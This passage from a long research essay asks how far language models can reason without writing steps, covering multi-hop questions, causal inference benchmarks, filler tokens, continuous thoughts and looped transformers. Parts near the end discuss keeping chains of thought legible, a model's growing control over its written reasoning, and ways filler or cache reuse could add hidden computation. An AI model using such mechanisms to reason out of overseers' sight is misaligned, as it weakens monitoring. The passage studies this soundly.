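| Ulm | Its longest river, then that capital | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | The city, its longest river, then that capital | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent could be chance, as each figure comes from 50 replies, but the fall from 62 to 20 percent is too large for that. The fall is also striking because Astra surely knows the extra fact, that Einstein was born in Ulm. The researcher estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The researcher suspects that Astra benefits from running some of its layers more than once.

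These questions lack one of Greenblatt's safeguards, so a model can sometimes guess the answer. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves six likely elements, so a model picking one at random would be right about 17 percent of the time. Guessing cannot explain scores of 62 or 70 percent, but Astra's 20 percent on the longest version is only four correct replies out of 20, so it may never have completed that chain.

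Adding hops does not always lower accuracy. In another question, the model must name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The grain is rice, so the answer is Richard Feynman. A longer version replaces sake with the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra got both right every time, whereas Sol scored 0 percent on the shorter version and 5 percent on the longer one. The flag, the drink and the grain are so closely associated with Japan that the model may reach "rice" in fewer hops than the question contains.

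Neither model ever decoded a message in a cipher that it had to work out from a single example. The general-knowledge questions that Astra gets wrong are much easier for people. The researcher estimates that someone who knew all the facts could answer any of them in less than two minutes, far less time than people need for many of the mathematics problems that Astra solves immediately.

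## Can networks infer causes without writing steps?

In 1986 C. R. Charig and colleagues compared treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery (treatment A) cured 273 of 350 patients, and a newer operation through a small puncture (treatment B) cured 289 of 350. B looks better overall, but A did better for small stones and also for large ones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
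| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Doctors had given A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure with either treatment. Stone size is therefore a confounder. To estimate what would happen if every patient got the same treatment, one can weight the cure rate for each stone size by its share of all 700 patients. Small stones made up 51 percent and large ones 49 percent, so:

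P(cure | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 ≈ 0.83

P(cure | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 ≈ 0.78

After this adjustment, A is the better treatment.

### How deep is the calculation?

Starting from the counts, the adjustment takes 16 operations, but many of them do not depend on each other, so they can be done in six rounds. In the first round, four divisions give the cure rates and two additions give the number of patients with each stone size. The second round adds those two numbers to get the total, and the third divides each by the total to get the weights. The fourth multiplies the cure rates by the weights, the fifth adds the results for each treatment, and the sixth compares the two sums. With a thousand groups of patients instead of two, there would be about 9,000 operations but only 24 rounds.

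A network may also get the right answer without adjusting for stone size. Treatment A has the higher cure rate for both stone sizes, so its weighted average is also higher for any weights applied equally to both treatments. To test whether a network adjusts, an experimenter would need a case where A is better for one group and worse for the other.

The count also leaves out the decision to adjust for stone size. The same table could instead have divided patients by whether they developed an infection after the operation. The treatment might affect the risk of infection, and comparing only patients with the same infection status would then hide part of its effect. If nothing else differed between the patients, the overall rates would be the right comparison, and B would be better. The numbers are identical in both cases, so a reasoner has to know which variables affect which to choose the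 right comparison.

A language model may have learned the relevant causes from its training text, or it may have to work out an effect from causal relationships stated in the question. In the hardest case, it gets only data and has to find the relationships itself.

### Recalling known causes

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, picked out the cause in 97 percent of pairs. This was 13 percentage points better than earlier methods, which used measurements of the variables.

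Matej Zečević and colleagues replied in the same year that language models are "causal parrots". Text contains many statements about causes, and a model can learn which ones go together without being able to infer a cause. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) makes a similar distinction between knowing from experience that a hot stove burns and working out a cause by formal rules.

People also mostly recall that altitude affects temperature, so the objection does not show that models are worse than people at such questions. But the 97 percent is poor evidence about whether models can reason through several steps without writing them down, because recalling one fact takes only one step, which models can easily do in a forward pass.

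### Deriving an effect from stated causes

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder in 2023 to test causal inference rather than recall. A computer program generates a small causal system of yes-or-no variables, calculates the answer to a question about it, and puts everything into words. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a model has to extract the causal structure from the story and then apply the rules of causal inference to it.

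Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. Guessing would get half of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 56 percent and GPT-4 scored 71 percent. Newer models did better, especially when they could reason in writing first:

| Model | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
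| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

How much the steps helped depended on the type of question. GPT-5.5 improved only from 96 to 99.6 percent on the average effect of a treatment, but from 71 to 94 percent on correlations, although correlations belong to Pearl's lowest level. The likely reason is that correlation questions require more arithmetic. Many of the treatment questions state two probabilities that the model only has to compare. A correlation question might say that 40 percent of people smoke, 10 percent smoke and cough, and 12 percent cough but don't smoke. To tell whether smokers are more likely to cough, the model has to calculate 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 and 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 and compare the results.

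Better arithmetic cannot explain every gain from writing steps. Some questions ask whether one cause affects another when the two are independent and only share an effect. The answer is always no, whatever the numbers in the question. With written steps, GPT-5.5 improved from 57 to 94.5 percent on these questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 73 to 70 percent. Writing may have helped GPT-5.5 recognise this causal structure.

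### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues doubt that high scores on CLadder reflect causal inference. They trained a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as the question's length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities. It scored 87 percent, higher than any of the language models scored without written steps. The CLadder program and its questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have picked up the same patterns in training.

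Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causal system and the background conditions from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models were still right 11 to 21 percentage points more often than chance. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

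The first of these results is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the correct answers without probabilities. A statistician could often guess the missing causal system from the probabilities in the question, since a question about a confounder will usually give separate figures for each value of the confounder. But shortcuts alone do not easily explain why written steps raised the scores by 9 to 15 points, so the models probably did calculate some answers when they could write out the steps.

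Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent without written steps and 50 percent with them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better. Something other than a lack of written steps must have caused these failures.

### Longer chains of causes

A small network can learn one rule of causal inference from examples. In 2024 Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues used what they call axiomatic training to teach a 67-million-parameter transformer from statements such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", followed by a question such as whether A causes C. The training examples were short chains, some with links that pointed the other way. The network then did well on longer chains, chains with the statements in reverse order, and branching systems. It matched or beat much larger models, including GPT-4, on this task.

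In a simple chain, a network could get the right answer by checking which variable comes first in the text. That shortcut fails when the statements are reversed, so the network had probably learned something more general. Still, finding whether a path leads from one variable to another is only a small part of causal inference, and it involves no probabilities or confounders.

The largest recent gain is on a set of 5,250 causal reasoning questions, one of 37 problem sets on which GPT-6 Astra was tested and had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 got 44 percent of the questions right and Astra got 100 percent. The testers' post does not describe the questions, so we cannot tell whether they require recalling causes, deriving an effect or finding causes from data. They may also contain shortcuts like those in CLadder. The result shows that Astra can answer some questions without written steps that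 GPT-5.5 could not, but it does not show how much causal inference those questions require.

### Finding causes from correlations

Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, has more than 200,000 items. Each gives a model only a list of which variables correlate, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but not with each other. If C caused both of them, or lay between them in a chain, A and B would correlate too. So if there are no hidden common causes and no coincidences, A and B must both be causes of C.

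Suppose all three correlate, but A and B become independent once the value of C is fixed. C may cause both A and B, or it may be the middle of a chain that runs in either direction. A causes C in only one of these three systems, so these facts don't imply that it does.

A standard method for such problems is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It has a fairly clear serial structure:

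1. Start with a link between every pair of variables, and remove the link if the two are independent, either outright or once other variables are fixed.
2. Find the places where two unlinked variables must both be causes of a third.
3. Use these arrows to work out the direction of other links where possible.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every system that remains.

The algorithm can examine all the pairs at once in the first stage, but each stage depends on the result of the previous one. The third stage can also require several steps in sequence. If A and B cause C, and C is linked to D, then C must cause D, since otherwise A and D would both cause C and the second stage would have found this. The same argument then gives the direction of a link between D and E.

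Only about 15 percent of the claims are valid, so a model could get about 85 percent right by always saying no. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and rarely accepts invalid ones. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) notes that none of the first 17 models tested performed satisfactorily and that some almost always said no. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports F1 scores of 20 for random answers and 29 for GPT-4. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, scored 95 after training on the task but only 55 when researchers reworded the items.

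Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested models that reason at length before they answer:

| Model | One prompt | A separate prompt for each stage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66 | 84 |

With a single prompt, both models did far better than GPT-4, and they did better still when a program passed the result of each stage to the next. Both results would be expected if the task needs intermediate results that are hard to keep track of. But the newer models also differ from GPT-4 in other ways, and their prompts explained the PC algorithm. A cleaner test would give one model the same prompt with and without permission to write intermediate steps.

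### Do models judge causes as people do?

Dettki and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four language models problems about two causes of one effect, such as two infections that can each cause a fever. The models and people rated how likely one event was, given the others. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.63 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the cases exactly as people did.

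Unlike people, GPT-4o treated causes as if they always produced their effects and nothing else could produce them. The models' answers also depended more than people's on whether a problem was about, say, economics or the weather. This suggests that the models relied more on what they knew about the subject, while people reasoned more from the structure of the problem.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites other work in which models made some of the same mistakes as people about causal chains and common causes. Models may still reach their judgments differently from people, since they can learn people's mistakes from what people write. People keep making several of these mistakes even when they have plenty of time, so avoiding them may not depend on taking more steps.

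### What observation cannot settle

Pearl argues that, without further assumptions, a system that only observes cannot work out what would happen if somebody intervened. Some people use this to argue that neural networks trained to predict data cannot infer causes. The argument is strong, but it concerns the information available to a network, not the number of steps the network takes.

Weather records could look the same whether air pressure moves a barometer's needle or the needle moves the pressure, so an observer can't determine which is the cause by calculating from those records alone. This limit applies to a human statistician and to any network, however many steps it writes before answering. A model's failure on such a question is therefore not evidence that it needed to write steps.

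One solution is to intervene, or to use data from somebody who did. The other is to assume something about the system, for example that the needle has no influence on the pressure. People who can distinguish observation from intervention in experiments also rely on such assumptions, because the experimenter usually tells them what could affect what. A language model gets both kinds of information from its training text, which includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of how things work. A network trained on numbers needs another source for the assumptions.

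### Learning to find causes in one pass

Several research teams have trained networks to infer causes from a table of data without writing anything. For training data, a computer simulates random causal systems and generates a table of observations from each. The network predicts the causal relationships from the table, and training adjusts its weights according to the true answer, which is known from the simulation. After training on enough simulated systems, the network can analyse a new table in a single forward pass. Researchers call this amortized inference because the heavy computation happens once, in training.

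*Learning to induce causal structure* (Ke, Chiappa et al., 2023) used this approach in CSIvA, a network that learns from both observations and interventions. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex et al., 2022) introduced a similar network, AVICI. Standard methods search among possible causal systems, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ of them, even without loops. AVICI instead estimates the probability of every possible link at the same time.

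Lorch and colleagues tested AVICI on systems of 30 variables that differed from its training systems in their structure, their mechanisms and their noise. The table gives F1 scores for the links it found, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Simulated data | AVICI | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear effects, observations only | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Nonlinear effects, observations only | 0.62 | 0.48 |
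| Gene activity, observations only | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Linear effects, with interventions | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Nonlinear effects, with interventions | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Gene activity, with interventions | 0.34 | 0.09 |

AVICI has eight layers, and Lorch and colleagues also trained versions with fewer. On nonlinear systems like those in training, a measure of how well the network separated true links from false ones rose from 0.64 with one layer to 0.83 with two, 0.94 with four and 0.97 with eight. On unfamiliar systems, it rose from 0.24 to 0.65. Extra layers also add parameters, so depth may not be the only reason for the improvement. But we would expect this pattern if finding causes takes several operations in sequence and eight layers can perform most of them.

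The simulations also supply the assumptions that Pearl's argument requires. AVICI's training systems have no hidden common causes, so it never learns to account for them. *Demystifying Amortized Causal Discovery with Transformers* analyses CSIvA on pairs of variables and finds that the network's training systems act as a prior, an initial assumption about which systems are likely. The network does well when that assumption fits the new data and the data could in principle reveal which variable causes the other. A straight-line relationship with bell-shaped noise doesn't reveal this because it looks the same in both directions, but many curved relationships do.

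### Learning to estimate effects in one pass

Other networks estimate how large an effect is, as in the kidney-stone example. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-layer transformer to do this. To make a training example, they take a table, choose some columns as the patients' characteristics, and relabel two others as the outcomes each patient would have with and without treatment. They then assign treatment using a random formula based only on the characteristics, and give the network just one outcome for each patient. Because the researchers have both outcomes, they can calculate the true effect.

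Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with eleven standard estimators on 310 data sets with known effects. They ranked the methods by how accurately each estimated the effect for people with different characteristics. CausalPFN had the best average rank, 2.3, and the next best method had 3.6. It was about as accurate as the best methods at estimating the average effect across everyone. The standard methods had the advantage of being tuned on each data set, whereas CausalPFN needed only forward passes.

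It is trained on the assumption that the table includes every confounder and that patients of every kind have some chance of getting either treatment. Without the column for stone size, the kidney-stone data would give it no evidence against B being better. When Balazadeh and colleagues tested versions of the network on systems unlike those in their training, the estimates were also far too confident, though a later correction fixed this.

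In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) simulated millions of causal systems and intervened in each one. They trained a network to predict what happened after each intervention from observations made before it. Some systems had hidden variables, so the method did not assume that the network had data on every confounder. They trained a second network, Dont-PFN, to predict ordinary observations from the same systems. Do-PFN was significantly better at predicting the results of interventions, so it had learned more than which events go together.

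In tests on six kinds of simulated system, Do-PFN was about as accurate as methods given the true causal graph, and it beat standard methods that also lacked the graph. When a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine, it gave a suitably wide range of possible results. Most of the tests used simulated data, so they are weaker evidence of how the network would do on real problems whose causes differ from those in the simulations.

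### An independent test

In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN, Do-PFN and a third network, CausalFM, on the same simulated systems. They kept each system and its true effect fixed, and changed only which variables the networks could see. The networks saw the confounder in one version, a variable through which the treatment worked in another, a random influence on who got treated in a third, and only imprecise measurements of the confounder in the last. Each version contains enough information to find the effect, but requires a different calculation.

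In three of the four versions, the lowest error came from a method that combines a network with a separate program. The network, TabPFN, was trained only for prediction. It estimates quantities such as the expected outcome with and without treatment, and the program then combines them using the appropriate formula. CausalFM had the lowest error in the version with the random influence.

Jung and colleagues also altered the systems to test whether the estimates responded correctly. Reversing the confounder's influence does not change the treatment's effect, but CausalPFN's estimates often changed. When the researchers doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not increase enough to match. The method with TabPFN generally handled both changes better.

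The divided method did better partly because its program had a formula suited to each version, while CausalPFN and Do-PFN got the extra variables as ordinary columns with no indication of their role. This difference matters less when the table includes the confounder, since CausalPFN's training covered that situation, but the divided method still had the lower error there. Calculating the intermediate quantities explicitly may have helped, but TabPFN is also a newer network and may simply predict better.

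## Can blank tokens, loops or special training replace written steps?

A written step gives a model another forward pass that starts from an earlier result, and another position in the text at which to calculate. Researchers have tried to supply one or both without readable text. They can put blank tokens before the answer, train a network on written steps and then remove them, feed the network's internal state back in place of a token, or run some of its layers more than once.

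| Substitute | Adds serial depth | Adds positions for parallel work |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | No | Yes |
| Training that removes the steps | No | No |
| Feeding internal states back | Yes | Yes |
| Loops | Yes | No |

### Filler tokens

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written steps with dots and found that the dots did not help. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that a network can learn to use them. They trained small transformers on puzzles such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The networks could solve these puzzles with a row of dots before the answer, but not when they answered immediately. Dots suit such puzzles because a network can check different combinations at different positions at the same time. But the networks learned to use the dots only if their training also included written steps that could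 be carried out in parallel.

Some recent large models benefit from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a count to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent. It raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 17 to 31 percent on two-hop questions, but only from 5 to 7 percent on three-hop ones. On Leo Gao's question about Euler's age and the faces of a cube, Gemini's accuracy rose from 20 to 80 percent.

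Repeating the question works about as well as filler. When the prompt contained no solved examples, including five copies of the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 65 to 85 percent on questions that asked for the sum of two facts. The copies add no information, but unlike dots, they may help by letting the model process the question's first words again with access to the whole question. In the first copy, the model processes those words without access to the rest.

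The tests of GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems also included counting as filler. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77 percent without filler. Counting to 10 added 2 percentage points, counting to 100 added 9.5 and counting to 500 added 12.4, while counting to 1,000 added slightly less than counting to 500. Most other sets gained 5 points or less, and on one set of questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered the score by 14 points. Filler adds no depth, so Astra must have already had enough layers to solve some of the mathematics problems it had failed.

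Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what models do at the filler positions. They used two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and four kinds of question:

| Question | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
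| Letter in a name the model must find | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, because a model cannot work on a question before it appears in the input.

One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. On such questions, the logit lens showed the first fact at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the lens usually still showed both facts but not the sum, so the model had failed at addition rather than recall.

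To test whether the models use these numbers, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied what the model had stored at the filler positions of the first question into its run on the second. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The filler positions therefore influence the result but usually do not determine it.

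The systems of equations are the best test of whether filler can replace a written chain, because each value depends on the one before. With written steps, each value appeared inside DeepSeek V3 immediately before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in successively higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. This looks like a single forward pass with more positions to work in, which is what the theory says filler can provide. Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and on only one task. Still, accuracy almost doubled with dots, so the model already had enough layers for many of these chains and had been failing for some other reason.

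### Training that removes the steps

Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to write out its working when multiplying. They then deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, trained the network further, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained. At each stage, the network had to work out only slightly more internally than before.

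At the end of this training, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy and no written steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it did not get past four-digit numbers. The successful network had no more layers or positions than the one that failed, so the improvement came entirely from what it learned.

Other researchers later compared a network trained this way with one trained in the ordinary way. University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* reports that the ordinary network struggled with long-range dependencies, meaning that it had to combine digits from distant places in the text. The running sums for 17 × 24, worked out from the right, show what a network has to keep track of:

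units: 7 × 4 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2

tens: 1 × 4 + 7 × 2 + 2 = 20, so write 0 and carry 2

hundreds: 1 × 2 + 2 = 4, so write 4

The tens digit depends on all four digits of the question and on a carry. In a longer product, a middle digit depends on many more pairs of digits. An example that contains only the final answer gives the network little indication of which pairs matter.

The network trained by gradual deletion had learned to store products of digits at some positions and retrieve them at others, in a tree-like pattern. To teach this more directly, the researchers took a two-layer network that had failed completely under ordinary training and added a second training goal of making the running sums (28, 20 and 4 in the example) readable from its internal state by simple probes. The network reached 99 percent accuracy without seeing any written steps, and its attention followed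 a similar tree, according to the University of Chicago article.

If two layers are enough, the ordinary network cannot have failed for lack of depth. More generally, a model that multiplies badly when it answers immediately may have been trained badly for that task. But multiplication is a favourable case, because its partial products do not depend on each other. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than a network's layers can perform, deleting the written steps during training cannot teach the network to do it without them.

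### Feeding internal states back

When a model writes a token, it reduces its final internal state to one choice from its vocabulary. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) avoided this step with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which uses the vector from the model's last layer directly as the next input. Each of these vectors passes through all the layers, so it adds as much serial depth as a written token while carrying far more information.

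Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, much as Deng and colleagues had. They replaced the first written step with thoughts, then the first two, and so on. On grade-school word problems, GPT-2 scored 34 percent with Coconut, compared with about 17 percent when it answered immediately and 43 percent with written steps. On a logic puzzle that required searching a network of links, the model scored 97 percent with Coconut and 78 percent with written steps. Deng and colleagues' method did as well as Coconut on that puzzle without any thoughts, so the staged training may explain the high score. On the word problems, however, Coconut outscored Deng's method, which reached 30 percent.

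Liang and Pan tested whether a related model, CODI, really solves problems step by step. CODI learns in two modes. In one it writes its steps, and in the other it passes through a fixed number of thoughts. Training pushes the internal state just before the answer to be the same in both.

The network had three layers and six thoughts. Its task was the chain of remainders described earlier, with 50 as the divisor. With inputs of 3, 4 and 6:

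3 × 4 + 1 = 13

13 × 6 + 1 = 79, which leaves 29

Using the logit lens, Liang and Pan found the intermediate result, such as the 13, at all six thoughts. They then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and restored the original internal state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the first thought corrected about 80 percent of the answers, and restoring it in the earlier layers at the second corrected about 70 percent, but restoring it at any later thought corrected none. The network had apparently computed the result early and then carried it along. It copied the last input, 6, directly to the answer position, bypassing the thoughts.

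On chains of three steps, both intermediate results appeared in the thoughts. On longer chains, only the last one or two did. Six passes through three layers make 18 layers in sequence, which should be enough for a chain of four, so the network probably did not use all its depth. Training only required the state before the answer to match, so the network did not have to use one thought per step. Coconut replaces the written steps one after another with thoughts, so it might behave differently.

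When the divisor was prime, accuracy fell and the intermediate results became faint or disappeared. Thoughts can therefore provide extra depth without the network learning to take more steps.

### Loops

A looped transformer gets its extra depth before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with this layout:

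text → 2 first layers → 4 shared layers, run r times → 2 last layers → next token

With r loops, a token passes through 4 + 4r layers. That makes 36 layers with eight loops, 132 with 32 and 260 with 64, although the model stores the weights of only eight layers. On every loop, the shared layers receive both their own previous output and the output of the first two layers, so the original input does not fade. The number of loops varied at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. The model can also stop early if another loop hardly changes its prediction.

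Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that the 3.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about eight loops on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but continued to improve beyond that on grade-school mathematics and programming. This would be expected if loops supply sequential steps, since completing an everyday sentence needs few of them. The model could also write a chain of thought, so loops can add computation before each token without replacing written steps.

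Raschka cites a 2025 experiment in which looping, or running the same layers repeatedly, made a network better at multi-step mathematics problems but left the amount of information it could memorise almost unchanged. Loops may still make existing knowledge easier to reach. In Zhang and colleagues' two-hop experiment, the second fact was stored in lower layers that the computation had already passed. A looped network runs those layers again, so it can retrieve the fact on the next pass.

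Developers have so far used few loops in released models. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped a little, but not enough to justify the extra computation, and that more passes made training less stable. They also got better results by training with loops from the start than by adding loops to a finished model, as *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) does.

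The number of loops normally limits how much a model can compute between one token and the next. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an exception. Models keep a cache of what attention reads from earlier positions, and a looped model normally keeps a separate entry for each loop. Geiping and colleagues describe a version that saves memory by reusing entries. If a model makes ten loops but keeps only five entries, the sixth loop overwrites the first. At the next token, the first loop can read a result from the sixth loop of the previous token, so the chain of operations can grow with every token, even if the tokens are only dots. In such a model, filler tokens would add serial depth as well as room for parallel computation.

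### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used loops. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to that of Geiping and colleagues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", meaning at most twice as deep.

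*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used loops for only part of the model. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the loops to keep the model's written reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised to share more details later. These statements don't include the number of layers or loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that a single pass through it is somewhat shallower than one through GPT-4.

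Pachocki's wording is ambiguous. Raschka thinks loops are highly likely, but notes that OpenAI could have reached the same depth by adding ordinary layers. Greenblatt pointed out that the statement would also be true if OpenAI were keeping the number of loops low for now but could easily increase it. It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth for each token or for a whole answer. The difference would matter if Astra reused cache entries, though there is no public evidence that it does.

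### Why did Astra improve so much?

The time horizon on competition mathematics rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, and memorised problems may account for part of the increase. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote new questions about Belgrade's airport, sake and similar topics to rule out memorisation, so it cannot explain Astra's lead on those.

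*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which a computer randomly generates new, long lists of small calculations, such as b = b − d and d = a + 1, and the model must immediately give the final value of one variable. Measured by the number of steps at which a model was right half the time, Astra handled about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Astra seemed to take statistical shortcuts on some of these lists, so the tester added versions with operations that make shortcuts harder, such as swapping two values. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled about three times as many steps as any other model tested.

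Depth alone does not obviously explain a sevenfold lead over GPT-4. If the number of steps grew in proportion to depth, doubling the depth would only double the steps and leave a factor of 3.5 unexplained. But the benefit may grow faster than that. One estimate, based on experiments with open-weight models, is that 1.3 times as many layers double the time horizon. Twice as many layers would then multiply it by

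2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6

If Sol is about as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep, this would increase the horizon from 3.6 minutes to about 22 minutes. But the researchers who made the estimate were not confident in it, and running the same layers again may help less than adding new ones.

Subramani suspects that loops help more than the total depth suggests, because the model gets several chances to look up facts and can pass much more than one token's worth of information from each loop to the next. This explanation fits the two-hop experiments with small networks. It fits the lists of calculations less well because they contain no facts to look up, although a network could also reuse layers that have learned to subtract.

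The other explanation is that Astra is a more capable model. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the gains to greater intelligence, not loops, but objects that this doesn't explain what lets the model take more steps internally. Raschka also thinks Astra's overall success comes mainly from better training methods and data, though loops may help a bit. The multiplication experiments make this explanation more plausible than Subramani allows, because a change in training alone took a two-layer network from complete failure to 99 percent accuracy. A model can take more steps in the same number of layers if it learns to use fewer layers for each step.

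The OpenAI system card gives only indirect evidence about whether loops improved Astra's ability to answer without a chain of thought. It reports that this ability has risen together with Astra's control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and that OpenAI is quite confident changes in architecture did not cause the greater control. If both had the same cause, loops probably did not improve the ability either, but the correlation does not establish a shared cause. If Astra does use loops, OpenAI could test their effect by training otherwise identical versions with and without them and comparing how many steps each can take before it writes anything.

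## Does the human evidence carry over to networks?

People have to go through intermediate results to work out an unfamiliar product such as 17 × 24. It may seem to follow that a network has to write such results down. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People need slow, deliberate steps for exact calculation and causal inference.
2. A forward pass is like fast human thought.
3. So a network needs written steps for exact calculation and causal inference.

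The argument also assumes that whatever makes people slow limits networks in the same way.

### Where the argument comes from

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out how few steps the brain has time for when people respond quickly. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to react to its inputs, and people can recognise an object or a word in about half a second. If each neuron takes 5 milliseconds, the longest chain that fits is

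0.5 s / 0.005 s = 100 steps

AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do most of its work in parallel, and they used this hundred-step limit to argue for networks of simple connected units.

In the mid-2010s Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, used a similar calculation to predict what deep networks could do. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, or ten times in a tenth of a second, so Sutskever inferred that a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng gave business readers a looser rule: AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

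Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a 2019 lecture that deep learning was good at System 1 tasks, such as recognising images, but needed new methods for System 2 tasks, such as planning and causal reasoning.

These claims don't show that networks need written steps. Sutskever and Ng inferred what networks can do from what people do quickly. The case for written steps depends on a further claim, which doesn't follow from theirs, that networks cannot do without such steps what people do slowly. Bengio did expect networks to struggle with slow thinking, but he wanted to change the networks themselves.

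A forward pass resembles a quick human response in its number of sequential steps. Each transformer layer has two main stages, so a 60-layer model has 120 stages in sequence. A chain of 120 neurons would take 0.6 seconds at 5 milliseconds each. But the number of steps doesn't measure how much each stage does, and one attention stage can compare a token with thousands of earlier ones. It also doesn't show whether a forward pass contains only automatic processing or something like deliberation too.

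### Global workspace theory

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something like deliberation inside Claude, guided by global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access in the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. It holds that specialised processors for functions such as vision, movement and language do most of the brain's work, in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

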